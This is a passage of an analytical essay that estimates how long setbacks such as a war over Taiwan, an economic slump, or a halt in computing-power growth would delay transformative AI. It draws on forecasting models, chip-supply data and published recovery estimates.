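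Such links are plausible. A war over Taiwan would interrupt the supply of chips to much of the world economy. According to the Taiwan post, it could also lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, with attacks on chip factories and data centers. A backlash might lead to the other two setbacks, since Bostrom's list of what could go wrong with a pause includes a recession and a conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating.

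The delays may overlap too. If the war and the depression each stop arrivals for 25 years and begin together, the halt lasts 25 years, not 50. The average delay is then 15% of 25 years, or 3.75 years, while adding the average delays from the two setbacks gives 5 years. If the depression begins five years after the war, the combined halt lasts 30 years and the average delay is 4 years. The 5-year sum is right only if the second halt begins when the first ends.

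Unrelated setbacks can also overlap, because a long halt leaves time for something else to go wrong. If a second setback occurs at a rate of 2% a year, there is a 39% chance that it begins during a 25-year halt. Much of the delay it causes would then overlap with the halt.

The safest method is to treat the combinations as separate cases, each with its own length and permanent share. Here the cases are war alone, depression alone, and both, each with a 5% chance. If the permanent share is 2% for either setback alone and 10% for the two together, the never-mass is 0.7 percentage points, of which 0.5 comes from the case in which both happen. A world that has to rebuild its chip factories with little money and few willing investors could well be in more lasting trouble than the separate estimates suggest. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that at least one setback happens, but it may make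 the damage worse when both happen.

### When the arrival rate is not constant

Few forecasters believe the arrival rate is constant, though assuming so keeps the arithmetic simple. The Forethought essay breaks down Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. He gives a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts arrives during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. These figures correspond to an arrival rate of about 11% a year now, 17% in the next term and 11% in the one after. From 2037 until his 90th percentile date, which is after 2050, the rate averages no more than about 6% a year.

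If the rate is highest in the next few years, the date of the setback matters much more. A war in 2029 would interrupt the most promising years, while one in 2045 would probably either come too late to delay advanced AI or interrupt a period of slow progress.

Suppose the arrival rate is 12% a year for the first ten years and 4% after that. The same 2% yearly risk of a 25-year halt now moves the median from 5.8 years to 6.3, an even smaller change than before. But if the halt begins at the start of 2029, the forecast can continue in two quite different ways.

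In one case, the setback only postpones the eight remaining years at 12%, which now begin in 2054. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a benchmark of this kind, in which a lab resumes after a pause on exactly the path it would have followed. The median date moves back 25 years, from late 2034 to late 2059.

In the other case, the high rate is tied to particular calendar years. If the rate is high now because investors are unusually enthusiastic, that enthusiasm may have faded by 2054, and the rate may resume at 4%. The median date is then 2071, so a 25-year halt delays it by more than 36 years.

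Which of these is right depends on why the forecaster expects the rate to fall. Some expect it to fall because money and hardware will become harder to add, and some of those opportunities might not return after a halt. Others expect it to fall only because they are unsure how hard the problem is. A forecaster who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 14% or 2% a year starts with an average of 8%. If ten years of work produce nothing, the higher rate looks less likely, and the average falls to 4.8%. But ten years in which nobody is allowed to work, or can afford to, give no evidence about how hard the problem is, so this forecaster should expect the rate after a halt to be about what it was before.

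Progress in AI may also change how often setbacks occur. The Taiwan post argues that most AI forecasts treat a conflict with China as a fight about AI, although one could easily start for other reasons first. It also accepts that progress in AI could affect whether and when China invades. If rivals become more willing to fight as transformative AI gets closer, war is more likely to break out just before transformative AI would have arrived. A forecast that assumes constant, independent rates for war and the arrival of AI would then understate both the chance that war comes first and the delay it causes.

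### When progress catches up

The example assumes that the arrival rate is the same after the halt as before it. But Bostrom warns that if a pause stops AI development while hardware and algorithms keep improving, the accumulated gains could produce explosive progress when the pause ends. He worries that this would be dangerous, but it would also make the delay shorter than the halt.

In the worked example, suppose the rate after the halt is 16% a year instead of 8%. The average wait after the restart is then 6.25 years instead of 12.5, and the overall mean falls from 17.5 years to about 16.3. If the catch-up is complete, any arrival that would have come during the halt comes as soon as it ends, which happens in 86% of setback cases. The mean is then about 15.3 years, and the 90th percentile is about 36 years instead of 45.4.

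If the rate recovers to only 4%, the average wait after the restart doubles to 25 years, and the overall mean rises to 20 years.

Many setbacks would also slow the work without stopping it. If the arrival rate falls to 2% a year for 25 years instead of to zero, transformative AI has a 39% chance of arriving during the slowdown. The average delay in the setback cases is then about 15 years.

Catch-up seems most likely after a narrow ban on training large AI models, and much less likely after a war that destroys the leading chip factories. Only the partial slowdown changes the median, from 9.8 years to 9.4. The other variations leave it unchanged because half the probability falls before the first halt can end.

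## How many years are lost when computing power stops growing

How long a setback would delay advanced AI depends on which of the developers' inputs it would cut, how much progress relies on that input and how soon anyone could replace it. The best-studied input is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems.

### Four kinds of damage

A setback can damage the supply of compute in four ways:

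- Growth stops. Developers keep every chip they have, but nobody adds more.
- Installed chips disappear, perhaps in an attack on data centers. The factories keep making new ones.
- The factories disappear. The installed chips still work, but nobody can replace or add to them until new factories open.
- The know-how disappears. Suppliers close, engineers retire or die, and nobody can get a new factory working.

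A pause in the growth of computing power should delay AI by no more than the length of the pause, as long as researchers keep working and growth resumes from the same level at the old pace. If the pause lasts five years, every later level of computing power arrives exactly five years late. Researchers have meanwhile had five extra years to improve their algorithms, so any given capability should arrive at most five years late. The delay could be longer only if the world also lost something else, or if growth resumed more slowly than before.

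### From compute to longer tasks

Estimating how far below that limit the delay would fall requires a theory of how capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose a simple one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a statistic from the AI testing organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

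The derivation has four steps:

1. Time horizon, *Y*, depends on training compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*. Twice the efficiency is as good as twice the compute.
2. The growth rate of *Y* is therefore *k* × (growth rate of *C* + growth rate of *A*), where *k* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute.
3. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute as well (*E*), and improvements may get harder to find. The yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ, where a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing at λ/β times the same rate, because the extra compute then just offsets the extra difficulty.
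4. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate, *g*. The growth rate of *Y* is then *k* × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates for years, which implies that *k* was constant. If it remains constant, time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

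The most important assumption is in the third step, which leaves out researchers, whether human or artificial. It therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI systems, and progress accelerates without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim accuracy only until any such feedback starts. Adding AI researchers could change the result a great deal, but adding human researchers changes it little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

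They tested the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share the same algorithms, so plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line, with the same slope in both families. The results nearly fit this pattern, with a single slope accounting for 91% of the variation that remains after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. At that slope, ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

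This is decent evidence for the first two steps, across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the authors don't call it decisive. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the line bends down slightly at the top. The test doesn't address the third step, because it holds algorithms fixed and so can't show what makes them improve.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

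The history of algorithms provides some evidence for the third step. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments in which most innovations brought small gains, totaling less than tenfold. Most of the past decade's efficiency gain came from a few changes that help more as compute increases. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with its predecessor, it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 in very small training runs and 28 in runs a hundred times larger. The reduction is about 91-fold when extrapolated to the scale at which the Transformer appeared in 2017. If compute had stopped growing in the early 2010s, the Transformer would have looked like a modest improvement.

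The usual counterexample is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that performed strongly despite American limits on chip exports. Its final training run took about an eleventh of the chip-hours of the largest Llama 3.1 model, on weaker chips, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*. Yet the innovations that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale.

Researchers may need little compute to find an idea even if they need a lot to benefit from it. The experiments that led to the Transformer were tiny by current standards, so researchers with a frozen stock of chips might keep finding such ideas for years. They would also have today's enormous stock to try them on. Nobody has a good measurement of how much this would help. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates of algorithmic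 progress by almost a factor of ten, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data.

### The forecast for a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute. In that projection, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030.

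AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on that trend. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so more of its growth to one month happens after the slowdown begins. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason.

The test data bend slightly, suggesting that returns to compute decline. If they do, the projected delay before AI can complete one-week tasks with 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Both delays result from slower compute growth alone, without a war or any loss of chips.

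Measured time horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a little over four months for the 80% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. Under the old trend, a one-hour time horizon in early 2025 would have grown to only about four hours by then.

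This makes the predicted dates less reliable, though it doesn't test the slowdown itself, which isn't expected until about 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI will reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2027, before the slowdown starts, and the four-year delay disappears. The faster pace also casts some doubt on the theory. Doubling every four months instead of seven is 75% faster growth, so if the theory is right, compute growth should have sped up by about the same amount. If it didn't, something else is contributing, perhaps new training methods or AI systems that already speed up research.

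### If growth stops completely

Given a value for β, Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms can be used to work out what happens if compute stops growing altogether, though they don't do this calculation themselves. With compute fixed, the rate of further improvement halves with every doubling of algorithmic efficiency if β is 1, and with every fourfold gain if β is 0.5. Both values are only illustrations. The table starts from their estimate that algorithms now improve about 3.5-fold a year.

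| | Time horizon doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| Compute frozen, β = 0.5 | 1.8 years | 5.7 years | 14 years |
| Compute frozen, β = 1 | 2.8 years | 16 years | 76 years |

Progress never stops when computing power is frozen, because researchers can keep running experiments on the old chips. Even a permanent freeze would therefore only delay transformative AI, as long as reaching it takes a finite improvement. But each doubling takes much longer than the last. A milestone one doubling away would come a year or two late, while one three doublings away might come decades late.

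The estimate of 3.5-fold a year is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten all the times estimated with computing power frozen.

### Stopping in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes much of what this theory leaves out. In it, human researchers contribute to progress, and AI systems gradually take over the coding. The model predicts when an automated coder will arrive and when superintelligence will follow. One of its developers set the parameters to match Daniel Kokotajlo's views and used the model to work out what would happen if compute for training and experiments permanently stopped growing.

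| Compute growth stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Stopping growth in 2027 delays the automated coder by about nine years, and stopping it in 2029 delays it by only about one.

The developer also explained the result with rougher arithmetic. In the model, ten times as much experimental compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many human coders only doubles its productivity. At the model's projected growth rates, compute supplies about 70% of the yearly growth in research effort. When compute stops growing, research slows gradually, because the existing chips remain and the shortfall in new ones grows each year. The speed of software progress falls toward 30% of what it would have been,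 and averages perhaps half over the first twelve years. Software accounts for about half of all progress, and the other half, which comes from larger training runs, stops. Overall progress therefore runs at about a quarter of its normal speed, and three years of work takes about twelve.

Stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 causes less delay than stopping it at the start of 2027, because fewer chips are missing and less work remains. On the model's assumptions, experimental compute would have grown about fifteenfold between the start of 2027 and the automated coder's normal arrival date, but only twofold or threefold from the start of 2029.

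The calculation uses only Kokotajlo's parameters, which have since changed. The AI Futures Project reported in early 2026 that his median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the automated coder, so the delay would probably be much closer to one year than to nine. Someone who expects the automated coder in 2040 should expect a long delay, because a freeze in 2027 would remove 13 years of the growth in computing power assumed in their forecast.

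Using AI to speed up AI research might make up the lost time, but the model limits that too. No matter how many AI coders a company has, they can raise its research effort by at most a factor of 15 unless it also gets more compute for experiments. Forecasters who think AI researchers could manage with far fewer experiments should expect a shorter delay.

### Stopping the work while the chips keep coming

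The delay is much shorter if developers stop work while compute keeps growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives an exact formula for the delay when a lab's progress depends on the total compute it has used for research. Suppose the lab's available compute triples every year, and it stops all work for the second year. A milestone due at the end of year 3 is then only about two months late, and one due at the end of year 4 is less than a month late. The delays are short because the lab does much more work in each later year than it missed in the second.

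Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines an extreme case, in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing, as the AI Futures Project has proposed. By 2033 the world would have about a hundred times as much compute. The project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of AI progress driven by AI) about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed that year, the explosion would run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and a year of progress would take about two weeks.

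### Losing chips, and losing factories

Losing most of the world's AI chips would usually be a smaller setback than a stop in the growth of computing power, provided the chip factories survive. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a year's deliveries exceed the whole existing stock. If a developer growing this fast lost 90% of its chips today but deliveries continued as planned, after one year it would have 1.3 times its original stock instead of 2.2 times. After two years it would have 3.9 times instead of 4.8, which is only about three months behind schedule.

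*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* reaches a similar conclusion using a more detailed model of attacks on AI infrastructure, which draws on the AI Futures Project's account of software progress. Destroying 50–90% of a country's AI compute has very little effect on its progress toward superintelligence. Destroying the leading chip and packaging plants, which number only about ten, can cause nearly ten times as much delay, because most of the compute the country will ever use hasn't been built yet. This works only if the attack comes early, because by the time AI is powerful enough to frighten a rival government, developers already have most of the chips they need.

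The overall estimate is a delay of about one to five years, and at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. A government could recover some of the lost time by seizing the surviving chips and giving them to its leading lab. In one of the model's scenarios, doing so almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on chips and factories.

These figures assume that the country under attack keeps building as fast as it can, whatever the cost. The essay concedes that investors and insurers may not want to pay for billion-dollar targets. If private money disappears and the government doesn't replace it, the country not only loses chips but also stops adding computing power, and the estimate is too low.

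Construction times provide a check that doesn't depend on any theory of AI progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long developers have to wait for each kind of new capacity:

| What developers need | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips from existing factories | About 6 months |
| A large data center | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center, with its own power plant | 2–3 years |
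| A major upgrade to an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Political will can shorten some of these waits. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three to five years for building a chip plant, so the longest wait in the table looks about right.

A world that lost its leading-edge factories but kept everything else might therefore go about five years without much new compute. By the upper limit for a stop in growth, that would delay advanced AI by at most about five years if production then returned to its old level and growth rate. Production probably wouldn't return all at once, because these waiting times are for one factory in a healthy industry, and projects to replace every leading factory together would compete for the same machines and engineers. If the work had to happen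 in two or three rounds, the delay could reach 10 or 15 years. But if the factories disappeared in 2029 and Kokotajlo's original parameters were right, the automated coder would arrive before the first new factory opened.

Epoch AI also argues that growth in compute will slow even without a setback, because larger projects take longer. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the time between planning a project and using the result, so a trillion-dollar cluster that the trend predicts for about 2030 would arrive around 2035. A baseline forecast should already include this slowdown.

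### What would turn years into decades

A large, permanent loss of chips could delay advanced AI by decades. One analysis used a modified version of the AI Futures model to estimate the effect of permanently losing 90% of compute while staff stay at current levels. Progress would be about six times slower than if compute and staff both stayed at current levels, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

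A tenfold cut in compute slows progress by less than a factor of ten because developers keep the models they have already trained, and because research depends less than proportionally on compute. Progress would be about 2.5 times slower if algorithms were very easy to improve, since the cut reduces research effort by that factor, and the full ten times slower if they were almost impossible to improve.

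The factor is about five for a cut two years before the automated coder. If growth stops in 2027, the automated coder takes about 12 years instead of three, and multiplying 12 by five gives a wait of about 60 years. This estimate is rough because the two calculations use different versions of the model and treat staff differently, but the wait would clearly last decades.

Slow growth after the restart could have a similar effect. If transformative AI still needs a hundredfold increase in compute, getting there would take about four years if compute triples annually and about 25 years if it grows by 20% a year. A lasting shortage of money could slow growth that much even if no chips were destroyed.

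Losing know-how is the hardest case to estimate, because the published waiting times all assume that suppliers still exist. Epoch AI's figure of two years for a factory upgrade, for example, includes 12 to 18 months for the delivery of equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. If ASML and its suppliers were gone too, somebody would have to rebuild that industry before the two years could begin. Each lost layer of the supply chain adds to the delay, and the layers have to be rebuilt largely in order. A delay of several decades seems plausible if enough of them disappear at once.

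The evidence suggests a single burst of destruction that spares the know-how would delay advanced AI by a few years, or perhaps 15 if rebuilding goes badly. A delay of several decades would normally require something that keeps preventing recovery. In the strike model, by far the most effective attack is to keep destroying 90% of new compute every month. A ban that governments keep enforcing, or a slump that keeps investors away for a generation, could also prevent recovery.

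## A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could wipe out much of the world's leading-edge chipmaking within weeks. But most of the companies that build chipmaking machines are elsewhere, so the industry could still get machines to rebuild with.

### Where AI chips come from

Taiwan has 62% of world capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31% for less advanced ones, according to a Bloomberg Economics analysis that Insurance Journal (2026) republished. Many articles give an old figure of more than 90%, which Taipei Times (2021) was already using. In 2022, Taiwan made 69% of the most advanced logic chips and South Korea made the rest, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reports.

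For AI chips, the figure is probably closer to 90%. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, write that nearly all the chips used for the leading models come from Taiwan, because only TSMC makes them at the necessary scale and precision.

The main exception is TSMC's own site in Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first plant is increasing production of 4-nanometer chips (smaller numbers mean newer generations) and already contributes to profits. The second plant is due to get its machines in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027. According to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek*, TSMC plans to start production at the second plant in the second half of 2027, but it will keep developing its newest processes in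 Taiwan.

Packaging is another bottleneck. An AI chip is unusable until its processor is joined to its memory, a difficult step called advanced packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in 2025 that even chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for key steps such as this. TSMC's first American packaging plant is expected to reach mass production only by 2028, according to a Russian trade report, MForum.ru's *TSMC планирует построить 12 фабов в Аризоне* (2026). A blockade in 2027 would therefore leave many American-made chips unfinished too.

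TSMC has now committed $265 billion to Arizona, which could eventually pay for ten chip plants and two packaging plants, but TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* notes that the company has given no construction timetable. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will have any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

Samsung and Intel are the obvious substitutes for TSMC. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre written before the Arizona plant opened, put American chipmaking one or two generations behind Taiwan's. According to TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand*, Samsung has won large orders from Tesla, and shortages of TSMC's chips are likely to last beyond 2027. With chips already scarce, TSMC's customers would have to outbid Samsung's existing customers in an emergency, and then redesign their chips for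 Samsung's process.

Japan and China could do less in the next few years. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reports that TSMC intends to make more advanced chips in Japan than it first planned, but weak orders have delayed its second plant there, according to MForum.ru. Chinese AI chips lag in performance, and Chinese companies struggle to make them in volume because American export controls block access to the best lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns.

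### The chance of an invasion or a blockade

Baram Sosis argues in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* that war could well come before advanced AI, for reasons unrelated to AI. China is building special landing barges and practicing amphibious landings with civilian ferries. Its armed forces reportedly hope to be ready for a conflict over Taiwan by 2027, their centennial. With Xi Jinping in his seventies, Chinese leaders may also see the next few years as their best opportunity before slower growth and a shrinking population weaken the country. Sosis accepts that this matters less to anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030.

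Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 35% in April 2026, which implies a rate of nearly 12% a year. Sosis quotes earlier Manifold figures of 37% for an invasion before 2030 and 22% for one by the end of 2027, but thought the 22% a bit high and bet against it.

Professional analysts seem much less worried. Recorded Future (2025), a security intelligence company, judged an invasion unlikely in the short term, partly because China almost certainly still prefers to absorb Taiwan without fighting. Bloomberg Economics also calls the probability low for now, though rising. It considers worsening tension without a major crisis the most likely of its five scenarios for the next five years. Neither gives a number, and "low" could mean 3% or 15%. Still, 35% looks too high. Traders have little reason to correct a play-money price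 when the bets pay out years later.

People disagree about whether a blockade is more likely than an invasion. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis*, a forum post, calls a blockade significantly more likely than a full invasion. Sosis also mentions prediction markets that give a more limited conflict a higher chance. Bloomberg rates a total blockade as improbable too, because it could easily escalate into war and still wouldn't guarantee China control of the island. The forum post quotes forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting site, of 20–50% for some kind of Chinese military intervention by 2035. That range covers both blockades and invasions, and perhaps smaller operations that wouldn't disrupt the chip trade.

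AI might itself become a reason for war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that Chinese leaders could decide the United States is about to pull decisively ahead in AI, and attack Taiwan partly to cut off the American supply of chips. The benefit to China shrinks as TSMC's American plants become self-sufficient, which gives China a reason to act early. Recorded Future, however, does not consider the chip industry especially relevant to whether or when China invades.

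War games provide a little evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a strategy game about the development of AI. In about a third of the most recent sessions, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized TSMC's plants. But people playing a game about AI are already thinking about AI, so their choices are a poor guide to Xi's priorities.

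### How the chips would stop

A blockade is the mildest way to lose Taiwan's output, because the factories survive. Bloomberg expects stocks of chips elsewhere to run out within weeks. If the plants had to stand idle for lack of imported materials, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. For simplicity, Bloomberg's calculations assume that a blockade lasts a year, but it thinks a real one would end much sooner. China might also begin with customs inspections that let some ships through.

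An invasion would probably damage the plants, because Taiwan is crowded and many military targets are close to economic ones. Even if every missile missed the plants, China would probably cut power or communications, and engineers might refuse to go to work during a siege. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that a plant needs complete lines of qualified machines, with service engineers, spare parts and extremely pure materials, and that losing one input can halt everything downstream. In 2025, for example, a power failure at a gas supplier stopped TSMC's Arizona operation for a few hours, according to MForum.ru. TSMC had to scrap thousands of wafers, and the site's profit for the quarter fell by 99%.

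The defenders might disable the plants themselves, so output could end even if neither army fired at a factory. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would blow up its most valuable industry, since the threat probably wouldn't deter China and the act would damage morale. They find quiet sabotage more credible, such as subtle damage to the photomasks, the patterned plates that carry a chip's design onto the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has added a remote self-destruct function to its most advanced lithography machines.

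China might instead capture the plants and try to run them for itself. It would need cooperative engineers, foreign materials and continued service from ASML. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that China would need years to replace those foreign supplies. If China did get the plants running, American companies would be in trouble, but a forecast of when transformative AI arrives anywhere in the world would change much less, because the plants would still be making chips.

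The damage could also spread to South Korea, which has most of the other advanced plants. In a 2024 version of Bloomberg's study, carried by The Columbian, the loss to industries that use leading-edge chips reached 85% in a war that also cut off much of South Korea's production. In the 2026 version, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%.

### How long recovery would take

Published estimates of how long recovery would take range from months to 15 years. One of the shorter ones, from a report that Sosis cites, is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Another, an industry estimate that the Taipei Times reported in 2021, is that replacing Taiwan's foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) would take three years and $350 billion.

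The two longest estimates come from *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 interview with two semiconductor policy specialists by Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk. One of them, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that losing Taiwan's engineers as well as its plants would set the industry back at least a decade. Schneider's introduction went further and forecast that world output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Sosis's gloomy forecast is a citation of this one, so it doesn't count as separate support.

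| Estimate | What has to happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Months | Surviving plants restart after a blockade | Insurance Journal |
| 20 months | Other firms catch up with TSMC | *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* |
| 3 years | Other countries replace Taiwan's foundries | Taipei Times |
| 10 years or more | The industry recovers without Taiwan's engineers | ChinaTalk |
| About 15 years | World output recovers from early-2000s levels | ChinaTalk |

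These estimates mostly measure different things. The 20-month figure seems to measure TSMC's technological lead. Samsung could match TSMC's best chip in that time and still make far too few of them. The three-year figure is about volume, but it seems to assume that builders can get machines and skilled staff when they need them. Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade assumes that they can't get the staff. Schneider's 15 years would require plants in other countries to stop too, presumably because they also rely on Taiwanese materials. Taiwan makes only about a fifth of the world's semiconductors, according to Vision of Humanity, and losing that fifth would not take total output back to the early 2000s.

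TSMC's Arizona project is a useful check on the three-year figure. TSMC announced it in 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, so the first plant took over four years, in peacetime and with TSMC's own engineers. The second plant is going faster, and a wartime government could override some of the permits and labor disputes that slow American projects. But everyone would be ordering the same equipment at once. According to Yadav and Reason, TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, so replacing its plants would mean replacing a large share of the ASML machines in use. Money is less of a constraint. At TechSpot's price of $25–35 billion per plant, $350 billion buys 10 to 14 of them, and TSMC has already pledged three-quarters of that sum to Arizona.

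Four to seven years therefore seems a reasonable guess for replacing most of Taiwan's AI chip production, if the war stays around Taiwan and its plants are lost. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* is more pessimistic than the industry estimate, calling replacement nearly impossible even over several years. The 2022 estimates are probably too pessimistic now, since they predate production in Arizona.

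The delay to AI would normally be shorter than the time it takes to replace the plants. If new deliveries of AI chips fell to a tenth of their prewar level for four years, a developer would end up with about 1.2 times its prewar stock, instead of the 23 times expected at the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. If production then resumed at its prewar level and growth rate, AI would arrive at most four years late, because a pause in compute growth usually delays AI by no more than the length of the pause.

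### Which assumptions lead to decades

For the loss of Taiwan's factories to delay advanced AI by decades, at least one of the following would also have to be true, and probably more than one.

Taiwan's know-how may be irreplaceable. *Silicon Island*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that other countries cannot replicate Taiwan's skills at scale. Taiwan's chip companies are clustered, so spare parts and repair staff are close by and experienced people move easily between firms. Breckenfeld called retraining such a workforce a generational effort. If he is right, new plants might ruin most of their output for years.

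This is the best argument for a very long delay, but it holds only if the engineers die, are trapped or refuse to work elsewhere. Hassan Khan, the other specialist in Schneider's interview, expected many Taiwanese engineers to find it hard to leave, but thought others would take their expertise to plants abroad. TSMC now has a working advanced plant in Arizona, with yields that its executives say are comparable to those in Taiwan. The leading makers of chipmaking tools are Dutch, American and Japanese. The evidence in CSIS's brief shows that Taiwan is the best place in the world to make chips, but not that nobody else could learn how in 20 years.

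If the war spread and also put South Korean and Japanese industry out of action, Samsung could not fill the gap, and builders would lose Japanese materials and tools. Sosis raises another possibility, that China disables American chip plants, perhaps by cyberattack, and the United States retaliates against Chinese ones. That might leave almost nobody making advanced chips. Even then, rebuilding could take 10 or 15 years instead of 40, unless the fighting continued or the suppliers were also gone.

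The war could also turn into a long standoff in which each side keeps sabotaging the other's new plants. This would resemble the repeated strikes that cause the longest delays in models of attacks on AI infrastructure. Bloomberg finds a war of a few months plausible, given the intensity of the fighting and limited stocks of weapons, but cyberattacks could continue after an armistice.

Finally, the money for more compute could run out. According to TechSpot, a classified industry report compares the economic shock of losing Taiwan's chips to the Great Depression. A slump on that scale could keep growth in compute slow long after the factories reopened, so a delay of decades might result more from the war's economic effects than from the fighting.

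### Why the delay might be short, or negative

Unless data centers were attacked, the chips that developers own when a war starts would keep working, and by 2029 or 2030 they will own far more than they do today. A war that starts after the decisive research is done may cause little delay. Under Daniel Kokotajlo's original parameters, a freeze in compute growth from the start of 2029 delayed an automated coder by only about a year.

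Developers could also use slightly older chips. Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading model on older chips, such as those China can make, might cost less than 10 to 20 times as much. At a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years and a twentyfold increase takes less than four. So even a large technological step backward would cause a delay of only a few years, provided that factories can make enough of the older chips. Samsung and Intel are much closer to TSMC technologically than the Chinese companies are.

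Governments might spend far more on AI in wartime. Sosis imagines secret crash programs if American or Chinese leaders recognize the importance of AGI during the fighting. A government could pool several companies' chips and might drop safety rules that slow development. Vision of Humanity expects the loss of Taiwan's plants to speed up chip projects in the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan that bureaucracy and limited capacity now hold back.

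It seems unlikely that all this would more than make up for the lost chips. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, another Manifold market, stood at 18% in December 2025. It has only a few hundred units of play money, and it resolves by whether a Metaculus forecast of the AGI date moves earlier after a war. It therefore measures forecasters' opinions rather than the war's actual effect, and one commenter notes that nobody could ever check when AGI would have arrived without the war. Still, a chance of roughly one in six or less seems about right. A military can buy existing chips from other users at once, but even an unlimited budget can't produce a new leading-edge plant in a year. The military would also want many of the same chips for weapons and intelligence.

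A war is most likely to accelerate AI development if it begins when advanced AI is already close, because chips would be plentiful and governments would be most likely to see AI as decisive. A war in 2027 is least likely to do so, because most developers would still need several more years of growth.

### The three inputs

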